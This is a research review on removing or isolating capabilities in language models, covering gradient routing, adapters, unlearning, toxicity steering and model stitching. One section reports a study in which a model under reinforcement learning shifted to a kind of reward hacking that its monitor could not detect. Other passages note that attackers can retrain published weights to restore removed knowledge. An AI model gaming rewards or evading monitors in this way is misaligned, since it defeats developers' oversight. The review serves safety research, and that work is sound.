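| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a frozen model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. GRAM closely matched filtering with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt had mostly hidden the topics, and a short round of retraining brought them back. LoRA's low scores on removed topics may partly reflect a weaker model, since the LoRA model was also worse at general stories.

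The samples show the effect more directly. In one, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. He finds a small glowing alien outside when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

The results depended a good deal on the two probabilities, p_as and p_cr. As the team raised p_as from 0 to 1, the ratio for retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one on. With p_cr at 1, the model came to depend on having a module on, and its score with all of them off fell to 0.79. A developer has to use trial runs to find settings between these extremes.

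The second test was more realistic. It used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed close to data filtering on general, retained and removed subjects. Retraining on about half a million tokens of a removed subject recovered little more knowledge of it in GRAM than in the filtered models, but undid most of the effect of MaxEnt.

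### The comparison with adapters on a frozen model

Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with a method that attaches modules after pretraining. They pretrained a model on the general data alone, froze it, and trained one LoRA for each specialist subject. Each LoRA had as many weights as one GRAM module, and both methods used the same total compute.

With fully labelled data, GRAM and LoRA performed about equally well in the 800-million-parameter model. With the virology module on, the virology score was about 0.98 for GRAM and 0.95 for LoRA. With both methods, raising a multiplier on a module's output from 0 to 1 gradually restored performance on that module's subject and left general performance unchanged.

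The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology. GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to data filtering at every size. The ratios for removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because a small model's progress on any subject is largely a matter of learning the language, while a large model goes on to learn the subject itself. But Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

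GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters is higher than the trend predicts because of how the team combined small batches into one large update. Up to 2 billion parameters, their procedure weakened what the specialist modules learned, so they compensated by showing the model specialist text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they corrected the procedure but kept the extra text. They plot their guess at the correct value as a dotted line. They also ran each method only once at the two largest sizes, so the evidence that the methods perform equally is weakest at the sizes most relevant to current models.

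A check at 200 million parameters, again with single runs, shows how much this detail matters. It used no extra specialist text.

| Method and procedure | General | Retained | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, original | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM, corrected | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA, original | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| LoRA, corrected | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The close match in the scaling tests therefore depends partly on tuning. With the corrected procedure, GRAM performed better on what it kept, but LoRA was more effective at removal.

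Another test separated the effects of module type and training method. The team built GRAM with LoRAs instead of small networks, and attached small networks instead of LoRAs to the frozen model. In models with 100 million parameters, the type of module made little difference and the training method mattered more, so the differences between the two approaches come mostly from when and how the modules are trained.

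### What the adapters owe to pretraining

The frozen model in these tests had never trained on the specialist text. Roland and colleagues describe LoRA here as adding capabilities back to a filtered model. Deleting the virology adapter leaves a model without virology knowledge only because the developer kept virology out of pretraining.

LoRA's success therefore doesn't show that an adapter can remove what a model has already learned. If the developer had pretrained on all the data, the virology knowledge would be in the frozen weights, and an adapter could only suppress it. MaxEnt started from a model trained on all the data, and its results show that late removal can be shallow even when it changes the model's own weights.

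The result favours attached modules for developers who are willing to filter the pretraining data. Filtering once and adding a LoRA for each sensitive subject is simpler than GRAM and works with common tools. But the specialist data were scarce and the model was trained on little of them, conditions that Roland and colleagues consider favourable to LoRA. Its limited capacity might hurt performance on larger subjects.

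The same result suggests a risk in publishing a filtered model's weights. If the developer can add virology to the model with a LoRA and 40 million tokens, an attacker who has the papers can do the same. The retraining test gave its attacker only about 1.3% as many tokens.

### Turning on several modules

GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were used together. With all four GRAM modules on, the virology score was the same as with the virology module alone. Adding the outputs of all four LoRAs made the model worse in every subject. One GRAM training run can therefore provide all 16 combinations of modules, whereas a developer using LoRA might have to train extra adapters for the combinations customers want.

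This is surprising because GRAM never trains with more than one specialist module on at a time, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation. GRAM's general weights are sometimes updated while a module is running, so they can adapt to it, whereas a frozen model can't adapt to its adapters. This may help, but the experiments don't test it.

### When half the labels are missing

All of these methods require labels showing which text is about virology. Labels for trillions of tokens have to come from classifiers that use little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which caught 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

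Roland and colleagues tested this in models with 400 million parameters by hiding the labels of half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran all its modules on that text and updated all the model's weights. The scores are for the model with every specialist subject removed.

| Method | General | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a frozen model | 0.99 | 0.85 |
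| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Filtering and LoRA have the same score because turning off the LoRA system's adapters leaves only the frozen model, which had learned from the same unlabelled virology papers as the filtered model.

GRAM's general weights were also free to learn from those papers, so its advantage needs more explanation. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in which labelled text first creates useful features in the module. When the model later trains on similar unlabelled text, the module is active and already predicts much of it correctly, which leaves little error for the general weights to learn from.

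As a toy example, suppose the model's prediction of some fact about viruses is u + v, where u comes from the general weights, v comes from the virology module, and the right answer is 1. Both start at 0, and training changes each part it updates in proportion to the error, 1 − u − v. Training on labelled papers updates only the module and brings v to 0.8. Training on unlabelled papers then updates both parts equally to remove the remaining error of 0.2, so u ends at 0.1 and v at 0.9. Deleting the module leaves a prediction of 0.1.

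Filtering uses no module, so the general weights learn the whole fact from the unlabelled papers and u = 1. The same happens with LoRA, because the adapter is added after the general weights have been trained on those papers. If absorption is the right explanation, it requires the module to be present during pretraining, and this is the strongest reason in these experiments to train modules with the model instead of adding them later.

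Some evidence supports the mechanism. Shilov and colleagues took a model they had trained on English and Spanish stories, removed all the masks, and measured the size of the gradients, meaning how strongly each text would change each set of weights. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the Spanish weights than English text did. But the gradients in the general weights were almost as large for Spanish as for English, which is hard to reconcile with leakage below 1%. The team suggests that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

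The older DEMix design, by contrast, sends each text through either a general network or a specialist one, never both. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, it removed the unwanted stories only when every one of them had a label. Because the specialist network doesn't run on unlabelled text, it can't reduce the error there, so it can't absorb anything from that text.

The team reports results only with every module off, so it isn't clear how well the modules would have retained knowledge of their subjects, especially since the team shrank them to an eighth of their usual width for this experiment. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday words, and the module may never have seen anything like it. Cloud and colleagues' result with "California" suggests that routing can spread to related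 material, but it doesn't show how far. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question.

### Subjects that overlap

Designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen require much of the same biology. If the general weights retain that biology, a capable model may be able to reconstruct some of what the deleted module contained. If they lose it, the model becomes less useful to doctors. Anthropic says that data filtering has the same problem and that some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

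Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that when gradient routing lets each source of text update only its own weights, the model can't learn what the sources have in common. The objection applies better to the earlier methods than to GRAM, whose general weights learned from half of the specialist batches.

NULLs, an alternative that doesn't mask gradients, gives each layer of a billion-parameter model 500 shared neurons that always run and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. For each of about six million Wikipedia articles, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks to switch on. Training on any article changes the shared neurons, but only a small fraction of articles change any given sink, so a fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks. Switching off those sinks removed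 such facts and kept the ones that other articles also contain, much as retraining without the article would.

One drawback of this fine division is that each sink serves about 6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles, so permanently deleting one article's sinks would slightly affect a great many others. In the Wikipedia tests, the team instead removed an article by running the model with a different article's sinks. This leaves the weights in place, so anyone who has them could switch the removed article's sinks back on.

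### Low loss and real tasks

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. A higher loss on virology papers probably means less ability to help with virology, but the models were too small for anyone to check this on hard laboratory questions. Even a small remaining ability might matter if it covers the one step an attacker needs.

GRAM's models also had no post-training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. A developer would have to decide which modules to leave on during this stage. If the virology module were on, the general weights might start to learn virology from the example conversations, but turning it off might mean that it no longer works well with the resulting assistant.

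Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. When Roland and colleagues shared GRAM online, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can learn continually or work out the missing knowledge. They replied that a user would have to give the model a large amount of virology, which takes extra compute and gives the developer a chance to notice. That defence works only if the developer runs the model, because nobody monitors what people type into a copy of published weights.

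### Routing that starts after pretraining

Some behaviour first appears in post-training, and gradient routing for it can start then. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. They froze a pretrained model and added two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only the adapter to be deleted learned from that attempt.

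Researchers tested routing on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code to check its answers. The monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. Penalising the attempts it flagged made the model switch to another kind, which it used about 26% of the time. When the researchers used routing and then deleted the second adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both adapters learned from everything, deleting the second one still left cheating in about 22% of attempts.

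The frozen model already cheated in 4.7% of attempts, but it learned to cheat regularly only during the reinforcement learning that the team controlled. An ordinary base model, by contrast, learns virology in pretraining. The routing has to be in place when the model learns the unwanted knowledge or habit, which means from the start for most knowledge and much later for some habits.

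## Whether a finished model already represents what a safety module needs

Gradient routing lets a developer influence where a model stores what it learns. A developer who attaches a module to a finished model has to work with whatever features the model learned in pretraining. Supporters of attached modules expect those features to be good enough, because tracking almost everything in varied text, including threats, insults and lies, helps a model predict it. Critics reply that pretraining reinforces a feature only as far as it helps predict the next token, so a model may represent a rare danger poorly or confuse it with something more common.

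In the two-bit example, no later module could recover what the hidden state had lost. Large models probably rarely lose a common concept that completely. More often, it is unclear whether a feature is distinct enough for a small module to read it, or to change it without disturbing other features.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one feature that a safety module could use, a direction in a model's activations called the toxic persona latent. Pushing the original model's activations in this direction, before any harmful fine-tuning, made it better at predicting sets of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost all the sets of correct advice. So the model already had the feature, and harmful fine-tuning could make more use of it. But this is only one feature, and unpleasant characters are common in ordinary text, so a finished model may not have the other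 features a safety module needs.

### Features that share directions

A language model tracks far more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so some features have to share directions, which researchers call superposition. At Harvard, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure how much one feature overlaps with the others. They give each feature i a direction vᵢ of length 1, which they find with a probe, and define its entanglement as

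Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that lies along the same line as another has an entanglement of 1.

Entanglement matters most for steering. Suppose the unit vectors for toxicity and informal speech have a dot product of 0.8. Pushing the hidden state 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech, so the model uses less slang as well as fewer insults. If the dot product is 0.1, the same push moves the hidden state only 1 unit away from informal speech.

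Some entanglement is unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, with N greater than M, a result called the Welch bound says that the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

For 12 features in 4 dimensions this gives √(8 / (11 × 4)) = √0.182, or about 0.43. The paper calls this the minimum average, but the inequality sets a lower bound only on the entanglement of the most entangled feature. The four axes and the eight diagonals (½, ±½, ±½, ±½) come close to this bound. Any two of these 12 directions have a dot product of 0 or ±½, so every feature has an entanglement of 0.5.

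A model can give one feature a direction nearly to itself and crowd the others together. To see which features get more separate directions, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional hidden state on text from three artificial sources, each generating four kinds of sequence. They varied how much of the text came from one source. When that source was scarce, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the other features, about 0.8. Even the well-represented features were therefore much more entangled than they needed to be.

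If the same thing happens in real models, filtering toxic text out of the training data could leave toxicity sharing a direction with more common features. An attached module would then have trouble suppressing toxicity without damaging those features.

### Adding toxic text to the training data

Li and colleagues tested this by pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, a small relative of Olmo 3. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. The team kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The resulting datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained each version twice.

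The forum text did little harm to general ability. In versions compared after training on the same number of tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no forum text to 32.8% with 20% forum text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

To look for a toxicity feature, the team trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in a layer's attention part. The probes classified 8,960 short texts from ToxiGen, which people had rated for toxicity. On average, they were more accurate in the model with 25% forum text than in the one with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The forum model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, and steering uses those heads.

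A gain of about one point is small, and it supports the case for attached modules as much as it weakens it. A model trained almost entirely on filtered text still had a toxicity feature, and most of its heads represented the feature nearly as well as those in the forum model. The two models differed somewhat more in the quality of the feature. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, the team counted about 6 toxic ones in the clean model and about 11 in the forum model. Sam and colleagues also found that pretraining data affects how well a probe can separate safe from unsafe text, though they changed when safety data was introduced instead of adding abusive text.

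### Steering the clean and toxic models

Steering showed a much larger difference than probing. The team used inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of chosen attention heads along a probe's direction while the model writes. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and used Perspective API, an automatic rater, to score the models' text for toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings. The table's last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general writing.

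| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
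| 10% forum text, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the forum text made the model more toxic. But weak steering cut that model's ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by 5, and raised the loss of both by 0.03. A moderate amount of forum text worked best. Above 10% forum text, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

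The forum model's advantage is less consistent when the two models have similar losses. With medium steering, the forum model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the clean model with strong steering. The forum model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The team had also used ToxiGen texts for its probes, which may have improved the results on that test. Strong steering of the forum model gave the lowest toxicity but raised the loss by 0.61, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost half.

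Other methods also worked better on the forum model. After preference tuning, its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller, 25.8 against 28.0. The team also tried pretraining on text with toxicity labels, the method of *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. The version with plain-language labels scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The forum model with weak steering did better on all three measures.

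The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Without steering, an optimised attack got harmful answers from each model at least 80% of the time. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the forum model, but with 200 prompts per model, the 7.5-point gap between the models could easily be chance.

These results suggest that a developer who plans to attach a module should choose the pretraining data with the module in mind. This approach suits a company that runs the model on its own machines and always steers it better than one that publishes the weights, because without steering the model is more toxic than one trained on clean text. The approach also works better for dispositions than for dangerous skills. For example, adding virology papers to the pretraining data might give the model a clearer feature for a detector to read, but it would also teach the model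 virology.

### How often a concept has to appear

Ten percent of pretraining is an enormous amount of text, and most dangers are much rarer than rudeness. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimate how common something has to be before a model represents it in a simple form. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they took a model's activation s for the subject (France) and tested whether a single linear map,

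Ws + b,

approximates the activation from which the model produces the answer (Paris). They estimated W and b from eight examples. As a test of the map, they used it to edit the activation for one subject and checked whether the model then gave the answer that belongs to another.

The maps worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together often enough in the training text. The average count needed was about 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. In the OLMo models, the correlation between the count and the quality of the map was 0.82.

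The threshold was roughly the same at every stage of pretraining. This favours late intervention, because it suggests a developer could add a missing feature during midtraining by supplying enough examples. It also suggests that a laboratory method described in only 50 papers may have no simple feature for a probe to find, however large the rest of the training set is.

Both inferences need some caution. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation but did not test whether adding examples made a feature appear, and some relations had good linear maps below the threshold. A category such as "help with a cyberattack" also differs from a link between two names because it covers many different texts, and a model may build it from common parts such as computer code and the intention to do harm.

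### Model stitching

If successful models all learn similar features, a developer can expect a new model to contain the features that a safety module used in an old one. Researchers test for this similarity with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). The researcher freezes both halves and trains only a simple map between them, usually an affine one,

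s(h) = Mh + b,

where h is the output of the first half, M is a matrix and b is a vector. The map is necessary because two networks can store the same features in different positions. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two networks without one, the result was wrong more than 99% of the time.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, revived the method and measure its success with a stitching penalty. For the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, it is

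penalty = (lowest loss of the stitched network over all simple maps s) − (loss of A on its own).

A penalty of zero or less means that B's features serve A's late layers at least as well as A's own do. (The paper's text has the sign the wrong way round.)

Lenc and Vedaldi took AlexNet, an image network that misclassified 43% of the test images, and replaced its early layers with those of a network trained to recognise places, such as kitchens and beaches. The error stayed at 43% when they replaced only the first layer, but rose to 65% when they replaced the first five. The first layers had learned general visual features, and the later ones had specialised.

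The map has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself and make any two networks look alike. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching from an untrained network, which gave a large penalty. Stitching together two trained networks that had started from different random weights gave a penalty of at most 3 percentage points. The early layers of a network trained without labels could also replace those of one trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points. Bansal and colleagues call the idea that all successful models learn roughly the same features the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike.

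One of their experiments resembles attaching a module to a finished model. They trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then stitched its early layers into a network that distinguishes ten classes, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The first half of its layers worked about as well as the ten-class network's own first half. Unlike the two-bit model, this network kept details that its task didn't require, at least until its later layers. A safety module may therefore get more of the information it needs from the middle of a model than from the end.

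### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to pairs of language models from the same family. For each pair, they trained two affine maps, one in each direction, to reproduce one model's activations from the other's on ordinary web text. They added a loss term to encourage each map to undo the other.

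The stitched models could still write, but not as well as the better of the two models they were made from. When GPT-2 Small's early layers fed GPT-2 Medium's late layers, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. The medium model's late layers could not make up for what the small model's early layers lacked. Joining Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

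A map of this kind can also carry a probe from one model to another. Suppose a probe on the small model computes w · h + c, and the map turns the large model's activation H into an approximate small-model activation PH + b. Applying the probe after the map gives

w · (PH + b) + c = (Pᵀw) · H + (w · b + c),

which is a linear probe on the large model. The developer needs no labelled examples from the large model, only ordinary text to train the map. Chen and colleagues moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 160 million parameters in this way. Across eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate on average as probes trained on the larger model directly. A second kind of probe, which reads a few selected features instead of the whole activation, transferred poorly on tasks about programming languages and human languages until the team retrained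 it.

They also tried to move steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. Each vector was the difference between the average activation on text in that language and on English text. The table shows how often Gemma answered in the target language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for it.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
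| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

The German direction transferred almost perfectly, while the Czech one hardly transferred at all. The Greek results are the most useful for safety because they show that a failed transfer doesn't mean the second model lacks the concept. Each model had its own Greek direction that worked at least 85% of the time, but the small model's direction worked only 4% of the time when mapped into the large model. Both models had the feature, but the map failed to connect them.

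For French, the larger model's own vector worked only 9% of the time, while the one from the smaller model worked 69% of the time. If the team had tried only the first vector, they might have concluded that the larger model had no usable direction for French.

Transfer tended to work better for languages more common in the web text used to train the map. Training minimises the average error, so it does little to make the map accurate for rare features. Many safety concepts are also rare in web text, so a map could lose them in the same way.

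Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the map's training data did not include the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Most safety modules work on chats, so a developer would have to fix this problem before transferring one.

How well a feature transferred also depended on what it responds to. The team identified features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while those that respond to meaning transferred either very well or very badly. Harm is mostly a matter of meaning, so a low average loss is weak evidence that a particular safety feature will transfer.

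### Unrelated models that stitch together

Failed stitches are hard to interpret, and successful ones can also mislead. In an early example, *Model Stitching* (2023) joined late layers of one image network to much earlier layers of another with surprisingly high accuracy. The paper suggests that networks may keep more detail in their late layers than people had assumed, but still recommends stitching as a measure of similarity.

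Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks represent the same information. They trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network's early layers into the digit network, using a map trained to turn each colour into a digit. The stitched network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. The patches contained no shapes, so the colour network could not have passed on any information about digits.

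A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the colour network turns red into (1, 0) and green into (0, 1), while the late layers of the digit network expect (3, 1) for a zero and (−2, 4) for a one. The linear map

(x, y) → x × (3, 1) + y × (−2, 4)

sends red exactly to "zero" and green exactly to "one". It needs only two well-separated groups at each end, and it doesn't matter what the groups stand for.

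Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Stitching at the later layers gave 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network on photographs. They also stitched a network for photographs into one that recognises birds by their songs. At the last layer, the combination sorted ten classes of photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on its own task.

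Stitching in the random clusters gave less than 5% accuracy at the two earliest layers, and stitching failed at every layer for some pairs of real networks. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that successful models converge on the same features, but they argue that stitching can't prove it, because well-separated clusters are enough for a good score.

In their reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) of Linköping University accept the criticism and change the test. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They train the map on these artificial images, requiring the stitched network to give the same outputs as the second network alone. They then test the stitched network on real images.

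If both networks rely on the same cues, the second network should also respond to the artificial image much as it does to the real one, and the map learns the right connections. If the first network relies only on a coloured pixel, the artificial image may contain little besides that pixel. The second network, which detects cats and ships, responds to it differently, so the map learns connections that fail on real images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels. Its measured similarity to an ordinary network quickly fell to chance in the deeper layers, although the two had scored as highly similar on the usual test.

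The new test works only if the map learns from the second network's responses, because correct labels would be the same for the real and artificial images. Nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the test against, and the experiments cover only image classifiers.

Smith and colleagues' most extreme cases probably apply less to Chen and colleagues' language models. Matching ten clusters isn't enough for a map that has to support predictions of every next token, and the maps were trained to match activations on the same text, not to produce chosen labels. But Athanasiadis and colleagues found that matching activations could also make networks that rely on different cues look similar. Two language models might therefore look similar on ordinary text even if one recognises harmful requests by their purpose and the other by a few alarming words.

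### Testing for a particular danger

Even a perfect measure of overall similarity could miss a rare safety concept. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 depends on recognizing a certain danger, and stitching raises the loss on those tokens by 3, a severe failure. The average loss rises by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice beside the losses in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Stitching can show that one model can use another's features, but a developer who needs a feature for a specific danger has to test for that feature directly.

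The Apple team's comparison of a text-only guardrail with a ladder network of the same size is a good template for such a test. A developer could repeat it with examples of a rare danger from sources outside the guardrail's training set. Otherwise the module might learn to recognise the source instead of the danger, much as the colour network's patches could pass for digits.

If the module fails, the developer has to find out why. The model may lack the feature the module needs, or the feature may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. More flexible modules can help distinguish these cases, but they need more labelled examples, which are scarce for rare dangers. If no module can find the feature, the developer can either run a separate guardrail on the text or train the model further on data where the feature is useful.

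## Whether adapters and memory added late can match those trained in

If a finished model lacks a feature that a safety module needs, a developer can add capacity with adapters or a memory. People who favour attaching modules expect this to work because the model already has most of what the module needs, and the addition only has to supply the rest. Others doubt it because the new weights have to work with the model's shared weights, which may already have settled into a poor compromise.

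The most direct evidence comes from research on languages and facts, where researchers have built similar components both ways.

### Sixty languages in one model

Adding more languages to the training text of a model of fixed size improves its multilingual performance up to a point, then worsens it. Researchers call this decline the curse of multilinguality. One possible cause is that each language gets a smaller share of the training. Another is interference, in which an update that improves the model's Finnish makes its Thai worse.

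*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding languages hurts performance only because the model sees less text in each one. The researchers trained models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, with 125,000 updates each. They then repeated the larger runs with up to 269,000 updates, so that the model saw as much text in each of the first 13 languages as the 13-language model had. Performance still fell as the number of languages grew, so interference between languages must be part of the explanation.

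X-MOD gives each language its own small module in every layer. The modules are bottleneck layers like those of Houlsby and colleagues, 384 numbers wide. The model has 270 million shared weights, and each language's modules add 7 million. A Thai sentence passes through the shared attention and feed-forward parts and the Thai modules, while all other modules stay off, so adding a language makes the model larger without increasing the computation per sentence. The modules and the shared weights train together from the first update, so the shared weights don't have to store everything specific to each language.

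For comparison, the team trained a model with the same layers but only one set of modules shared by all the languages. Both models use the same number of weights and the same amount of computation on a given sentence.

The team then fine-tuned both models on English examples of several tasks and tested them in other languages. They also added seven new languages after pretraining while keeping the shared weights frozen. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the models pretrained on 60 languages.

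| Task | Pretrained languages, X-MOD | Pretrained languages, shared model | Added languages, X-MOD | Added languages, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 62.8 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 54.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| Answering questions (MLQA) | 66.7 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 60.7 |

The gap between the two models varied widely by language, which the averages don't show. X-MOD scored 73.4 on finding names in Swahili and the shared model scored 57.2, but the two were level in English. X-MOD also had some advantage in the comparison on added languages, because it got new modules and a new vocabulary for each language, while the shared model got only the vocabulary.

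### Adapters on a model that already has the problem

To test late adapters, Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a shared model without modules for 100,000 updates, then froze it and trained an adapter on each target language for another 25,000. On XNLI, the adapters' scores rose and fell with those of an ordinary shared model trained on the same languages. Adding adapters afterwards did not repair shared weights that interference had damaged.

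This is the clearest early evidence against adding capacity late, but the paper shows it only in a graph, for one task and one training schedule. Pfeiffer and colleagues say other schedules would be equally valid and that finding the best one would take more work.

The result may well come from having only a few million new weights to correct what 270 million shared weights do badly. The 50% ceiling in the two-bit example doesn't explain it, because these adapters sit in every layer and can act before information is lost.

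Another of the team's experiments supports adding modules late. They pretrained two X-MOD models on different sets of languages, then added to each the languages that only the other had been pretrained on. For example, one model learned English in pretraining and German afterwards, and the other learned them in the opposite order. XNLI accuracy in a language was about the same whether the model had learned it during pretraining or afterwards. Having already trained on a related language made no measurable difference.

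So a module added late can match one trained in from the start if the shared weights are already suited to working with modules. X-MOD's were, because they had been trained with other modules from the start. Late adapters failed on the ordinary model because of how it had been trained before they were added.

Modules trained from the start are not always better. X-MOD, which has such modules, did slightly worse than the shared model when both were trained on only 13 languages for 125,000 updates. With twice as much training, X-MOD was ahead in English and had nearly caught up in the other languages.

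### Why a 2021 study seems to disagree

*The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU* (Kunz and Holmström, 2024) cites earlier work as showing that adapters added after pretraining perform about as well as adapters included in it. That would contradict the X-MOD result, but the earlier work made a different comparison.

*Revisiting Pretraining with Adapters* (Kim, Shum and colleagues, 2021) adds every adapter to a finished model, RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. Some adapters first go through what the paper calls pretraining, an extra round of training in which they learn to fill in missing words in the texts of a particular task. They then train on labelled examples from the same task. Other adapters train only on the labelled examples.

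Across eight text-classification tasks, the adapters that skipped the extra round averaged 84.3, and those that went through it averaged 83.4. The whole difference comes from one dataset of partisan news with only 65 test articles. Without it, the averages are 83.1 and 83.2.

The study does offer some support for late adapters. Fine-tuning all of RoBERTa's weights gave an average of 84.1 once Kim and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, so adapters with about 1.4% as many weights did just as well. But RoBERTa already processed English well, and the tasks only involved identifying a topic, an opinion or a relation between terms, so its shared weights did not need correcting.

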